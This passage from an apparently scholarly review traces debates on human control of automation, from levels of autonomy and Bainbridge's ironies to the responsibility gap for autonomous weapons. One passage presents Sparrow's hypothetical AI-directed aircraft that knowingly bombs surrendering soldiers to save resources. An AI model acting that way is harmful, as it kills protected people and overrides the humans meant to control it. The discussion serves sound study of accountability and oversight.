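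One could keep the single number by giving some functions more weight. If deciding counts for half the total, analysing and acting for a fifth each, and acquiring information for a tenth, System A scores 3.7 and System B 6.1. But the scores then depend on the weights, which express a view about which function matters most for control. It is not obvious that deciding should count most. In System A the controller makes the decisions, but the computer's analysis determines which conflicts come up for decision.

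Experiments suggest that performance also depends on which functions are given to the computer. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber reported an experiment in which people and a computer divided a simulated control task in different ways. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the computer selected among the options, the operators had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. The experiment covered only one laboratory task, but it suggests that sharing a task is not always better than dividing it.

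Kaber later doubted whether levels of automation were much use to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that a model of trade-offs could meet some of these doubts. In the basic trade-off, more automation generally improves routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. Knowing this can help engineers choose between designs, but not decide what to put on the controller's screen.

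### The work that remains

By the 1980s, people in many workplaces were doing what Fitts's group had advised against. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such jobs go wrong and argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

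She argues that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can specify. The operator is left with the rest, including the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are often the hardest, and the leftover tasks together rarely make a sensible job. Mostly the operator has to watch the process and take over if something unusual happens.

Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. People are bad at watching for rare events, and a computer may make decisions too quickly or by methods too complicated for anyone to check. An operator who takes over needs physical skill and a good understanding of the process, but people maintain these by using them. Someone who has been running a plant by hand also already knows what state the process is in, while someone who has only been watching may need time to work it out during an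 emergency.

The problem can get worse as the machine improves. Suppose an operator works 2,000 hours a year and the automatic system fails once every 1,000 hours. The operator has to take over about twice a year. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the operator will take over only about once every five years and will have had almost no practice at handling emergencies. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of automated plants could draw on skills they had learned by running the process by hand, but their successors would never acquire those skills.

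People can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when an automatic system does the same work as before while its operator slowly becomes less able to correct it. But this decline does not depend on the level of automation alone. Bainbridge suggested that operators could practise on simulators or run the process by hand for part of each shift. Two plants with identical equipment could therefore have operators with very different degrees of control, which makes it doubtful that human control ends at any fixed level of autonomy.

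Later engineers generalised the point. In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings gave the name "substitution myth" to the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot. The robot may do many things on its own, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it. This work differs from doing the chores and requires different skills.

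An invented example shows how the mistake arises. A controller handles ten flights an hour, spending three minutes per flight calculating the route and three minutes talking to the pilot. A computer then takes over the calculations, but the controller still needs two minutes per flight to enter the data and check the results. The ten flights therefore take 50 minutes, not the 30 expected on the substitution view. The manager notices the spare ten minutes and assigns the controller two more flights, which fill the hour again. Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this last step the law of stretched systems. People use an improvement to work faster or do more, so the workload does not fall as promised.

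Sidney Dekker and Woods went too far in 2002 when they concluded that designers should stop asking "who does what" and consider how people and machines can work as a team. As de Winter and Dodou point out, designers cannot tell from theories of teamwork whether to automate a given function, and someone who builds a control room has to decide. The substitution myth does not make dividing the labour unnecessary, but it is a good reason to expect surprises from any division and to test the whole arrangement instead of the machine alone.

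### Against levels of autonomy

Planners in the American armed forces had meanwhile treated levels as steps toward full autonomy and used them to schedule the development of new equipment, a purpose for which levels were poorly suited. In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop debating how to define levels.

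The task force consisted of retired senior officers, technologists and academics. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, its members unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the problems and successes they had examined. They reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, which change during the mission and often run at the same time, and that the division between person and computer may differ from one function to the next. For example, a drone might hold its altitude automatically while an operator steers its camera and an analyst interprets the pictures. Ten minutes later the operator might be flying it by hand, so no single level describes the drone or even one flight.

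The task force did not blame Sheridan for this. It thought his levels described what happens in a system, and that others had misread them as a series of milestones. Its deeper complaint was that buyers and developers treated autonomy as a component they could add to a vehicle, when it was a capability of people and machines together. It also held that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". This was a reasonable description of military practice in 2012, but it does little to settle whether people can control a particular machine, because "some degree" covers both an operator who watches every movement and one who reads a report the next morning.

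Bradshaw and colleagues welcomed the recommendation and added further objections to levels. Describing autonomy in levels implies that different kinds of work are interchangeable and that people and machines take turns, when they do much of their work at the same time. It also conflates self-sufficiency and self-directedness, the two senses of autonomy that Bächle later borrowed. A machine can be very good at looking after itself and still have little freedom from outside control, so it has no single place on a scale.

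Bradshaw and colleagues use the early Mars rovers as an example of a capable machine with little freedom. NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act on their own and the consequences of failure were serious, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability and little freedom is a burden to its operators. Even if a machine has plenty of both, people may not understand what it is doing, so designers also have to show its state and what it will do next.

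On Bradshaw's account, greater capability does not by itself reduce human control, because people decide how much freedom to give a machine. The rovers could have become far more capable without gaining any independence from NASA. People who expect a break in control usually imagine the opposite, that machines escape human control as they become more capable. The account's weakness is that it assumes people can always withdraw the freedom they have granted. NASA could do this with a slow rover that waited for instructions, but it may not be possible with a machine that can do irreversible harm before anyone has time to respond.

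Like most attacks on levels, the article is an essay with no new experiments, written by engineers who favour a particular approach to design, in this case teamwork between people and machines. But its main objection does not depend on that preference. If two things vary separately, a one-dimensional scale will misrepresent some combinations of them.

### High automation with high control

In 2020, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, raised a similar objection about control. He thought the ten levels had limited designers' imagination by suggesting that more automation must mean less human control. He instead proposed a chart with separate axes for computer automation and human control.

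An airbag belongs in the corner with high automation and low control, because it has to inflate before a driver can react. Playing the piano belongs in the opposite corner. Shneiderman was most interested in designs with a lot of both, such as a phone camera. The phone sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaky hand. The photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, sees the result at once, and can edit it or try again.

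Someone who believes that control is zero-sum is right about the shutter speed, since the phone has gained exactly the control that the photographer lost. But most people care about the picture, and many of them have more control over it than they would with a manual camera they could not operate. More seriously, if a patient can press a button on a pain-relief pump for another dose, a limit on the number of doses per hour takes away one choice but also makes it safe to give the patient the button. Whether the patient has gained or lost control depends on whether one is asking about each dose or about the pain.

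Shneiderman offered a framework for designers and did not measure how much control people had. Still, a few sound examples are enough to refute the claim that more automation always means less human control. They do not show that designers can combine high automation with high human control for every task, and designers should not try to do so with airbags.

A more practical defence of levels comes from regulation. SAE International, a standards body for the car industry, has published a scale of driving automation since 2014. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. At level 4 nobody needs to take over under those conditions,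 and at level 5 the system can drive wherever a human driver could.

Regulators need categories like SAE's levels. California, for example, requires a permit to test cars at level 3 or above on public roads. Police officers and insurers also have to know whether the person in the driving seat was supposed to be watching the road, and a profile of four scores would not show this. SAE's levels also avoid some of the faults that the Defense Science Board found in the military ones. They cover only driving, and they apply to a particular feature while it is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in a village.

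None of this contradicts Shneiderman, because the SAE scale mainly sets out who has which duty, not how much control anyone has. A driver asleep at level 2 still has the duty to supervise but has no control of the car. The scale misleads people who read it as a ladder of progress, because moving from level 2 to level 3 puts the driver in the position that Fitts's group and Bainbridge warned about, of someone who has stopped paying attention and must suddenly take over.

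Level 3 also does not indicate how long the driver will have to take over, so the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, had to specify this separately. A driver who does not respond has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop, except in an urgent case such as a serious fault.

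## Studies of people and machines at work, 1987–2016

Engineers who divide tasks between people and machines have to guess how each will behave. From the 1980s, several anthropologists and historians observed how people used machines already in service. Some concluded that the capacity to act is spread across all the people and machines in a system, a view known as distributed agency. On that view, it is a mistake to ask whether the human or the machine is in control, because control belongs to the whole system. The observations behind this view are careful and hard to dispute, but the conclusion about control is less secure, because many things that help to produce a result do not control it.

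### A photocopier with a plan

Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 report that became a book in 1987, grew out of a complaint that a Xerox photocopier was too complicated. The complaint puzzled the designers, since even a complex copier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, spent about 20 hours watching people use the copier in offices. They were plainly confused, and she was too, so she decided she needed a video record.

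She then filmed newcomers using a version of the copier with a computerised "expert help system", which displayed instructions one step at a time. She gave them tasks that had caused trouble in offices and did not help them. Some worked in pairs, which was useful to her because partners have to tell each other what they think is happening.

The help system followed a plan. Users first answered questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound, and the program chose a matching procedure. From then on it could detect only changes in the machine, such as someone closing a cover or pressing Start. After each change it worked backwards from the last step of the procedure to find what was still undone, and displayed the instructions for that step. Sometimes this worked very well. When one pair repeated a job with the document still on the glass, the program skipped the instructions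 for placing it and went straight to the Start button. It did this because the cover was closed, although it had no record of the first attempt and could not detect the document.

Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns that separated what the machine could detect from what it could not. The table condenses one incident in which two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. This copier took all the pages at once, but the users apparently expected to feed them one at a time.

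| What the users were doing | What the machine detected | What it displayed | The designer's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading page one, intending to load the others later | Paper in the document handler | An instruction to press Start | The user has loaded the whole document |
| Pressing Start, then asking whether it had made four copies of the first page | Someone pressing Start | A message that the copies were ready | The job is complete |
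| Replacing page one with page two | Paper in the document handler | An instruction to remove the originals | The user has yet to clear the machine |

The program could not continue until they removed the page, but they were waiting for an instruction to copy it. They had made their mistake at the first step, but each display seemed to confirm that they were doing well. Suchman calls this a garden path. The opposite case is a false alarm. One pair wanted five copies of a bound document, got a single sheet and thought they had failed, although the copier had only reached an intermediate stage of the job.

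Suchman attributes both troubles to unequal access to the situation. Anyone standing nearby would have heard the question about the first page and understood the problem. The program registered only a few traces of what the users did, but the users read its displays as responses to everything they did. They supplied much of the understanding they seemed to find in the machine. Suchman compares this with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found advice in the answers and explained away the contradictions.

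Suchman writes that the design "unilaterally administers control over the interaction", but what it does next depends on the user. The designer had fixed the sequence, the program selected the display, and the users decided what to load. None of them could correct the error, because the users did not know what the program required and the program had no information about what they wanted. Control was mostly missing, so it would be odd to call it shared. This is a problem for the zero-sum assumption, because the users had lost control of the job without the machine gaining it.

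Suchman also compared a plan to a map, which is useful only to a traveller who can look at the terrain. She concluded that writing the plan for an action is not enough to control it, because someone still has to fit the plan to the circumstances. Her evidence came from newcomers to one machine, and she did not count how often each kind of trouble occurred. She acknowledged that a designer could easily make the program check for a second page. That would have prevented this mistake, but the program would still have had no access to what the users said to each other.

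### A cockpit and its speeds

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, studied people who knew their machine thoroughly. He was a qualified pilot, and over six years he observed more than 100 flights from airliner cockpits. His 1995 paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* gives a simplified account of one task on the MD-80, a medium-sized jet, because a full record of a real approach would have too much technical detail for most readers.

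The task arises because a wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an aircraft up at low speed. As the crew slow down to land, they extend panels called slats and flaps, which make the wing larger and change its shape. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, and getting it wrong near the ground can kill everyone on board.

About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small pointers called speed bugs to those numbers on the rim of an airspeed dial. When the needle approaches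 a bug, the pilot who is flying calls out the next wing setting and the other moves the lever.

During the final approach, the pilot who is not flying must report any deviation of more than five knots from the target speed. An orange bug marks the target, and its base happens to be about ten knots wide, so the pilot only has to see whether the needle points at any part of the base. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that the specification did not set the width of the base.

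The bugs let a pilot judge whether two pointers are close together instead of remembering several numbers, reading the dial and comparing them. Hutchins argues that the bugs replace one task with an easier one without improving the pilot's memory, and that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. Someone could know everything about the two pilots' memories and still not know how the speeds get from the booklet to the wing. Because the speeds appear on the card and on both dials, the crew can also catch a mistake in one place by checking it against another.

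Hutchins credits a cockpit with a memory in the sense that it stores a state and uses it later to organise what people do. This sounds strange, since nobody would say that a shopping list remembers what is written on it, but the claim is reasonable in the sense he intends. He supports it with detail that an observer could check.

The cockpit is a sociotechnical system, meaning machines together with the people, rules and organisations that make them work. Particular people can still be in control of such a system. Airline procedure specifies who calls for the flaps and who moves the lever, and the checks work partly because these duties are so clear. The orange bug can also set the target for the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed.

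### The person with the gun

The French sociologist Bruno Latour made a more radical claim, that the things people use are actors too. He set it out in a 1994 essay on technical mediation and again in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), using the American debate over guns as his example. Opponents of guns argue that guns kill people, and the gun lobby replies that people kill people. Latour thought both sides wrongly assumed that the person and the gun each had a fixed nature before they came together.

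1. An angry person wants to hurt someone but is not strong enough.
2. Once the person has a gun, the options change and the goal may change as well. Someone who meant only to injure may now mean to kill.
3. The gun is different too, because a gun in an angry person's hand is not the same as one in a drawer.
4. So nobody can explain the killing by the properties that the person or the gun had separately.
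5. The actor is therefore a new one, a person-with-a-gun, and responsibility for the action must be spread across its parts.

The fourth step is sound. Suppose an angry attacker without a gun kills in 1 attack out of 100, a gun left in a drawer kills nobody, and an attacker with a gun kills in 20 attacks out of 100. Removing either the attacker or the gun would prevent the extra 19 deaths, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a tool merely transmits its user's will.

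But the same reasoning applies to a match and the oxygen in a room. Neither produces a fire alone, and nobody concludes that the oxygen shares control of the fire. The fifth step needs a further reason to treat everything that makes a difference as an actor. Latour mostly just defines an actor as anything that changes what happens, and a definition cannot establish that guns bear responsibility in the ordinary sense.

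### Control or only causation

Something contributes to a result if the result would have been different without it. To control the result, it must also respond to the gap between the present state and a goal, according to the account of feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave in 1943. By these tests, several of the things in the studies contribute to a result but do not control it.

| Part of the system | Would the result differ without it? | Can it correct a departure from a goal? |
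|---|---|---|
| The attacker's gun | Yes | No |
| The speed card | Yes | No |
| The autothrottle | Yes | Yes, for the speed someone has set |
| The pilot | Yes | Yes, and the pilot can choose another speed |

Latour's example shows only that causation is shared. The cockpit is better evidence against the categorical distinction, because the pilot and the autothrottle can both correct the aircraft's speed during the same approach. Even there, only the pilot chooses the target speed.

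An advocate of distributed agency can reply that this test overlooks how much the pilot's control depends on things that don't themselves exercise control. If the crew opened the booklet at the wrong card, they would fly accurately at the wrong speed. The reply is strong, because a person's degree of control varies with their cards, dials, training and colleagues. In this sense control belongs to the arrangement of people and equipment, even though only some parts of it exercise control.

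The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to describing people and things in the same terms. "Epistemological Chicken" (1992) discusses a study by Latour's colleague Michel Callon of an attempt to farm scallops in a French bay, in which Callon described the scallops as actors that might agree or refuse to attach themselves to the collectors. Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could tell what the scallops had done. A sociologist who relied on marine biologists would only be retelling the biologists' account with less expertise. A sociologist who didn't would have no other source, because scallops cannot report what they did. Collins and Yearley thought that describing things as actors sounded daring but returned authority on the natural world to scientists, whose claims sociologists had been learning to examine independently.

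Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that they had never meant to attribute intentions to things. They wanted to study how people come to divide the world into agents and objects, and could not do so if they assumed the division. This is a fair defence of a method. An accident investigator might likewise begin without deciding whether the pilot or the software was at fault. But the investigator would need engineers who understood the software, and would learn nothing more from calling it an actor. The investigator would eventually have to treat people and machines differently, because only the people can explain what they were trying to do or change how they work in future.

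The objection is much less damaging to Suchman's study. She stated that she was not ascribing intent to the copier, and her main finding was that the users and the machine had very unequal resources for making sense of each other.

### Autonomy as the effect of an arrangement

In a later edition of her book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), Suchman turned from asking whether machines are like humans to asking how people make the two seem similar or different in practice. She and the technology scholar Jutta Weber then applied this approach to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), which traces the idea of an autonomous machine through early cybernetics and the later school of behaviour-based robotics.

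Cybernetics had described people and target-seeking torpedoes in the same terms, so a machine could count as self-directed without having a mind. Behaviour-based robotics added the idea that a robot did not need a detailed internal model of the world either. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT began building robots from simple layers of behaviour that linked sensors to motors. One layer might make the robot avoid obstacles while another made it wander. Such a robot can cross a cluttered room even though its program doesn't describe a route, because its path results from its rules, its body and the furniture. It may therefore lose its autonomy in different surroundings, such as deep sand.

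Suchman and Weber keep the idea that capacities for action arise from relations, but they do not credit a robot's capacities to the robot alone. Someone chose its sensors, wrote its rules and decided where it would run. In their view, autonomy is an effect of a configuration, a particular arrangement of people and machines. A factory robot, for instance, can work all night without help because engineers have built its surroundings to match what it can sense.

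Suchman and Weber argue that people are answerable for these configurations because people create them and could create others. On their view, a general could not excuse a massacre by blaming the configuration. The laws of war also require humans to account for acts of killing, which a machine cannot do. Humans and machines can therefore be parts of a single system even though only the humans owe an explanation. Suchman and Weber also regard growing military automation as the result of investments and practices in which people can intervene, not as an inevitable advance.

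### Mindell's three myths

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who had worked on undersea robots, found support for that view in the history of exploration and flight. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he argued against three myths about autonomy.

The first is linear progress, the belief that machines advance from direct human operation to remote control and then to independence. Mindell's experience in oceanography did not fit this sequence. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operated a crewed submarine, a robot on a cable and free-swimming vehicles, and scientists continued to use all three because each was good at different work. The free-swimming vehicles became less isolated as underwater communication by sound improved, because people on the ship could see some of the data during a dive and redirect the vehicle.

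Engineers had already criticized the second belief, replacement, as the substitution myth. The Predator drone, for example, had no pilot on board, but it needed a crew on the ground and analysts to study its video.

The last myth is full autonomy, the idea that a machine can act entirely on its own. Mindell recounts that an early idea for the Apollo guidance computer needed only two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home, but the astronauts got something far more interactive. When the automatic landing system was taking Apollo 11 towards a field of boulders in 1969, Neil Armstrong switched to a less automatic mode and steered past them. The computer was still turning his commands into engine and thruster firings, though people often say that he landed by hand. The commanders of the five later landings also took over near the end. Armstrong could not have flown the lander without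 the computer, so on the Moon more automation did not simply mean less human control.

Mindell's cases are good evidence against linear progress as a general law. They are less representative than they might seem, because his expeditions were expensive and had experts available who were eager to take part. A company that runs a thousand delivery robots, by contrast, has a strong incentive to remove people wherever it can. Taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, although their operators employ staff who help when a car gets stuck.

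His claim about full autonomy also depends on what counts as human involvement. If designing the machine and choosing its task count, no machine will ever be fully autonomous, not even one that nobody can stop.

### A sharp line in the law

In April 2016, Suchman advised governments on where an autonomous weapon begins, at an expert meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), she told the delegates that autonomy is a capacity of configurations of people and technologies. But she also argued that lethal autonomous weapons were unlawful and that states should prohibit them.

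Suchman's argument draws on her photocopier study. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers have to fit the rule to the situation, just as travellers fit a map to the terrain. According to Suchman, a machine's designers must specify unambiguously when it should act, and no one can do that for a category that depends so heavily on circumstances. She borrowed the computer scientist David Parnas's distinction between software that follows its specification and software that is reliable in use. Simulated tests can show that software follows its specification, but they cannot guarantee that real conditions will match those the designers assumed.

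The argument is weaker against machines that learn. A program can learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures without anyone writing down a definition of a cat. Suchman replied that learning programs still depend on data in specified formats, which is true but does not show that they must fail. Her better point is that opponents in war work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave, so training examples may be a poor guide. This raises a question of reliability, which people can investigate, but does not prove that the task is impossible. She also acknowledged that soldiers find it increasingly difficult to identify combatants. A fair test would therefore compare soldiers' errors with the machine's, though she reasonably put the burden of proof on those who want to field the weapons.

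The organisers asked whether a set of indicators could measure a weapon's level of autonomy. Suchman answered that automation has degrees, but that there is a discontinuity once target selection and attack are so automated that the system is no longer designed to require human control. In that sense, she called autonomy "a discrete system indicator rather than a matter of level or degree".

This is compatible with Suchman's other views, though it may look like a return to the categorical distinction. Many people and machines can contribute to an attack even if the law requires a person to make one particular judgment. The line she draws also differs from the supposed break in control, because it concerns what designers require, not how much control anyone has. A badly written rule might permit a system whose operator has one second to veto a strike, and therefore almost no control. Suchman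 worried most that automation would make human control impossible by leaving too little time to assess a situation, as Wiener had feared in 1960.

### Negotiating responsibility

In "Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots" (2014), Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson argued that public debate treats a robot's autonomy as a black box. Engineers usually mean operational autonomy within limits that people have set, but the public thinks of moral autonomy and infers that nobody can be responsible for what the robot does. People negotiate who is responsible for a robot when they design, test, buy and use it, and the robot's degree of autonomy does not determine the outcome.

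Suppose an army buys a drone that chooses its own route. The contract could make the manufacturer answerable for navigation faults, the commander for the area to be searched, and the operator for watching the drone's progress. If the drone then strays over a border because the commander entered the wrong coordinates, nobody needs to ask whether the drone was the real agent. The army could also have divided these duties differently, or neglected to divide them at all. On this account, people allow responsibility gaps to develop and can often prevent them.

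The account explains how people can remain responsible for an action even when many machines contribute to it. But a negotiation over responsibility can produce an unfair result, especially if the operator is the least powerful party. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers insist that the operator is responsible for preventing every border crossing, and the drone gives a warning two seconds before it crosses. An operator who needs ten seconds to read the warning and turn the drone around would be formally responsible for the crossing but could not fairly be blamed for it.

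## Killer robots and the demand for human control, 2004–2020

Noorman and Johnson pointed out that people can agree in advance who will answer for a drone. Ten years earlier, a philosopher had argued that for some machines no such agreement would be fair, because nobody would have enough control over them to deserve the blame. Campaigners made a similar argument to governments in 2012, when they called for a ban on "killer robots", and diplomats were soon discussing how much human control the law should require. The arguments for this demand do not require a strict choice between human and machine control, although the demand sounds like that categorical distinction turned into a rule. Some of the people who tried to define the required human control ended up allowing machines to do a great deal.

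### The learning elevator

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from ordinary practice. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explained the difference by control. The instructions for a device, whether written or just understood, tell users what it will do and so transfer control from the manufacturer to them. Nobody's instructions for a candle cover an explosion. His argument about machines that learn runs roughly as follows:

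1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. People who cannot predict a machine's behaviour do not have enough control over it.
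4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things the machine does.

Matthias added that society could not do without such machines, so it would have to live with a responsibility gap or find a new way to deal with it.

One of his examples is a group of elevators in an office tower. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the control program should learn to keep idle elevators there and to stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the program has changed its own settings since installation. There may even be a proof that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but that doesn't rule out a long wait like this one.

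Matthias thought that programmers had been losing control step by step as their techniques changed.

| Technique | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|
| Conventional program | Nothing, because the programmer can read and correct every instruction |
| Expert system, which reasons from stored rules | Knowledge of the order in which the program applies the rules |
| Neural network | The ability to read what the program has learned, as opposed to testing it |
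| Learning while in use | A finished version to test |
| Genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces the program | Authorship of the program |
| Agent that moves around, on the internet or on Mars | The chance to notice a fault in time |

Matthias concluded that the designer "gradually transfers this control to the machine itself". This is the zero-sum assumption, and the table does not support it. Programmers lose something in every row after the first, but the machine does not necessarily gain it. Programmers cannot read what a neural network has learned, for example, but neither can the network. Matthias also says that some of the control passes to the machine's surroundings. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle is lost in a hole during a sandstorm. The technician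 had too little control to be blamed, even though the vehicle had not taken control from anyone.

The argument survives without the assumption. It requires only that human control fall below what responsibility demands, wherever the rest of it goes.

The third step is the doubtful one, because people can sometimes control an outcome without predicting how a machine will reach it. The elevator company could add a rule that no one waits more than five minutes, whatever the program has learned. The company still could not predict which elevator would come, but the rule would have prevented the half-hour wait. Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers could not foresee each diagnosis, but they arranged for its errors to be mostly false alarms instead of missed cancers. Limits like these work if someone can describe the unacceptable outcome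 in terms the machine can measure. This is easy for a long wait, but much harder for an attack on a soldier who is trying to surrender.

### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when a machine does it.

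1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine its choice.
4. The machine cannot, because only something that can suffer can be punished.
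5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He writes that we treat people like vermin if we kill them and nobody takes responsibility. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons that make it typical for nobody to be responsible for a death.

The second and third premises rely on Sparrow's earlier principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. On this principle, machine control does exclude human control, but the principle is false of people. Someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder, although the assassin is as autonomous as anyone else. International law can also hold commanders responsible for the crimes of troops under their effective control. Sparrow could reply that these people are to blame for something they did themselves, such as hiring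 a killer or failing to supervise. But a commander who launches a robot he has good reason to distrust is also to blame for something he did himself. The gap then remains only where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still bombed the column. This is a smaller gap than Sparrow claimed, though it could still be large if such machines were common and hard to test.

Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their officers do not control them but too young to bear the blame. When child armies fight, he writes, "no one is in control", and he expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. His argument therefore assumes that at most one party is in control, and that human control ends before the machine can be held responsible, although he says the boundaries are fuzzy.

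*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, objects that Sparrow's argument has an incoherent presupposition. There is something odd about a machine that makes real decisions but cannot answer for them. Child soldiers show that beings with minds of their own can be in this position. It is less clear that a weapon can be, and Sparrow does not claim that existing weapons are. He compares those to long-range artillery, whose commander is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. His argument concerns future machines with internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values.

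Other critics tried to fill the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. This answers Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to punish commanders for what they could not control, since a volunteer has less reason to complain. But signing gives that person no more control over the aircraft, so while the blank check may provide someone to blame, it doesn't address the objection that the soldiers died because nobody could stop the machine.

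Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every decision to kill would be a temporary remedy. Combat would eventually become too fast for people, enemies would jam the radio links, and armies that kept human approval would be at a disadvantage. He also noted that approval may mean little when the person relies on a machine's judgment. A fighter pilot whose computer labels each aircraft as friend or foe decides to fire, but if the label is wrong, it is hard to say that the decision was entirely the pilot's.

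### Two documents in one week

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, included the responsibility gap in its case for a ban. It argued that if a robot could identify and attack a target, it would be unfair to blame the commander, programmer or manufacturer, and pointless to punish the robot. This resembles Sparrow's argument, but it covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whether or not the weapon has anything like beliefs or values. The campaign had taken an argument about something close to moral autonomy and applied it to operational autonomy. For weapons with only operational autonomy, Sparrow's comparison with artillery may well fit better.

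In applying its three loop categories, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human supervised it too little to make a difference. It quoted the military analyst Peter Singer on C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer said operators have half a second to veto the machine's decision, and few are willing to overrule what they regard as its better judgment.

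By that standard C-RAM looks fully autonomous, yet Human Rights Watch did not propose to ban it. The group called such guns automatic because they carry out a programmed sequence in a structured environment, and thought them less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and fire at munitions. These reasons are sensible, but they concern the weapon's targets and location rather than the operator's control. If lack of human control were the only objection, the ban would clearly cover C-RAM.

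Two days later the Pentagon published *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), its directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the directive's categories to the organization's own. The table also shows what each category of weapon could do without special permission.

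| Category in the directive | Position of the human | Use without special permission |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks targets, or types of target, that a person has selected | In the loop | Lethal force |
| Human-supervised: selects targets while a person can intervene | On the loop | Local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but not against people |
| Autonomous: selects targets with nobody supervising | Out of the loop | Non-lethal force against equipment, such as jamming |

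For anything else, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before development and again before it entered service. Human Rights Watch called this in effect a moratorium, and wrote that the directive required a human "in the loop" for lethal force, a phrase the Pentagon had not used. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, thought it looked like a "stony rejection" of a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use such weapons under certain guidelines. Gubrud's reading is closer to the text, since the directive made lethal autonomous weapons harder to approve but also set out a procedure for approving them.

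The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the new version had grown from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits. The new definition omits the word "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the text still defines an operator as a person, so the omission caused less alarm than it might have.

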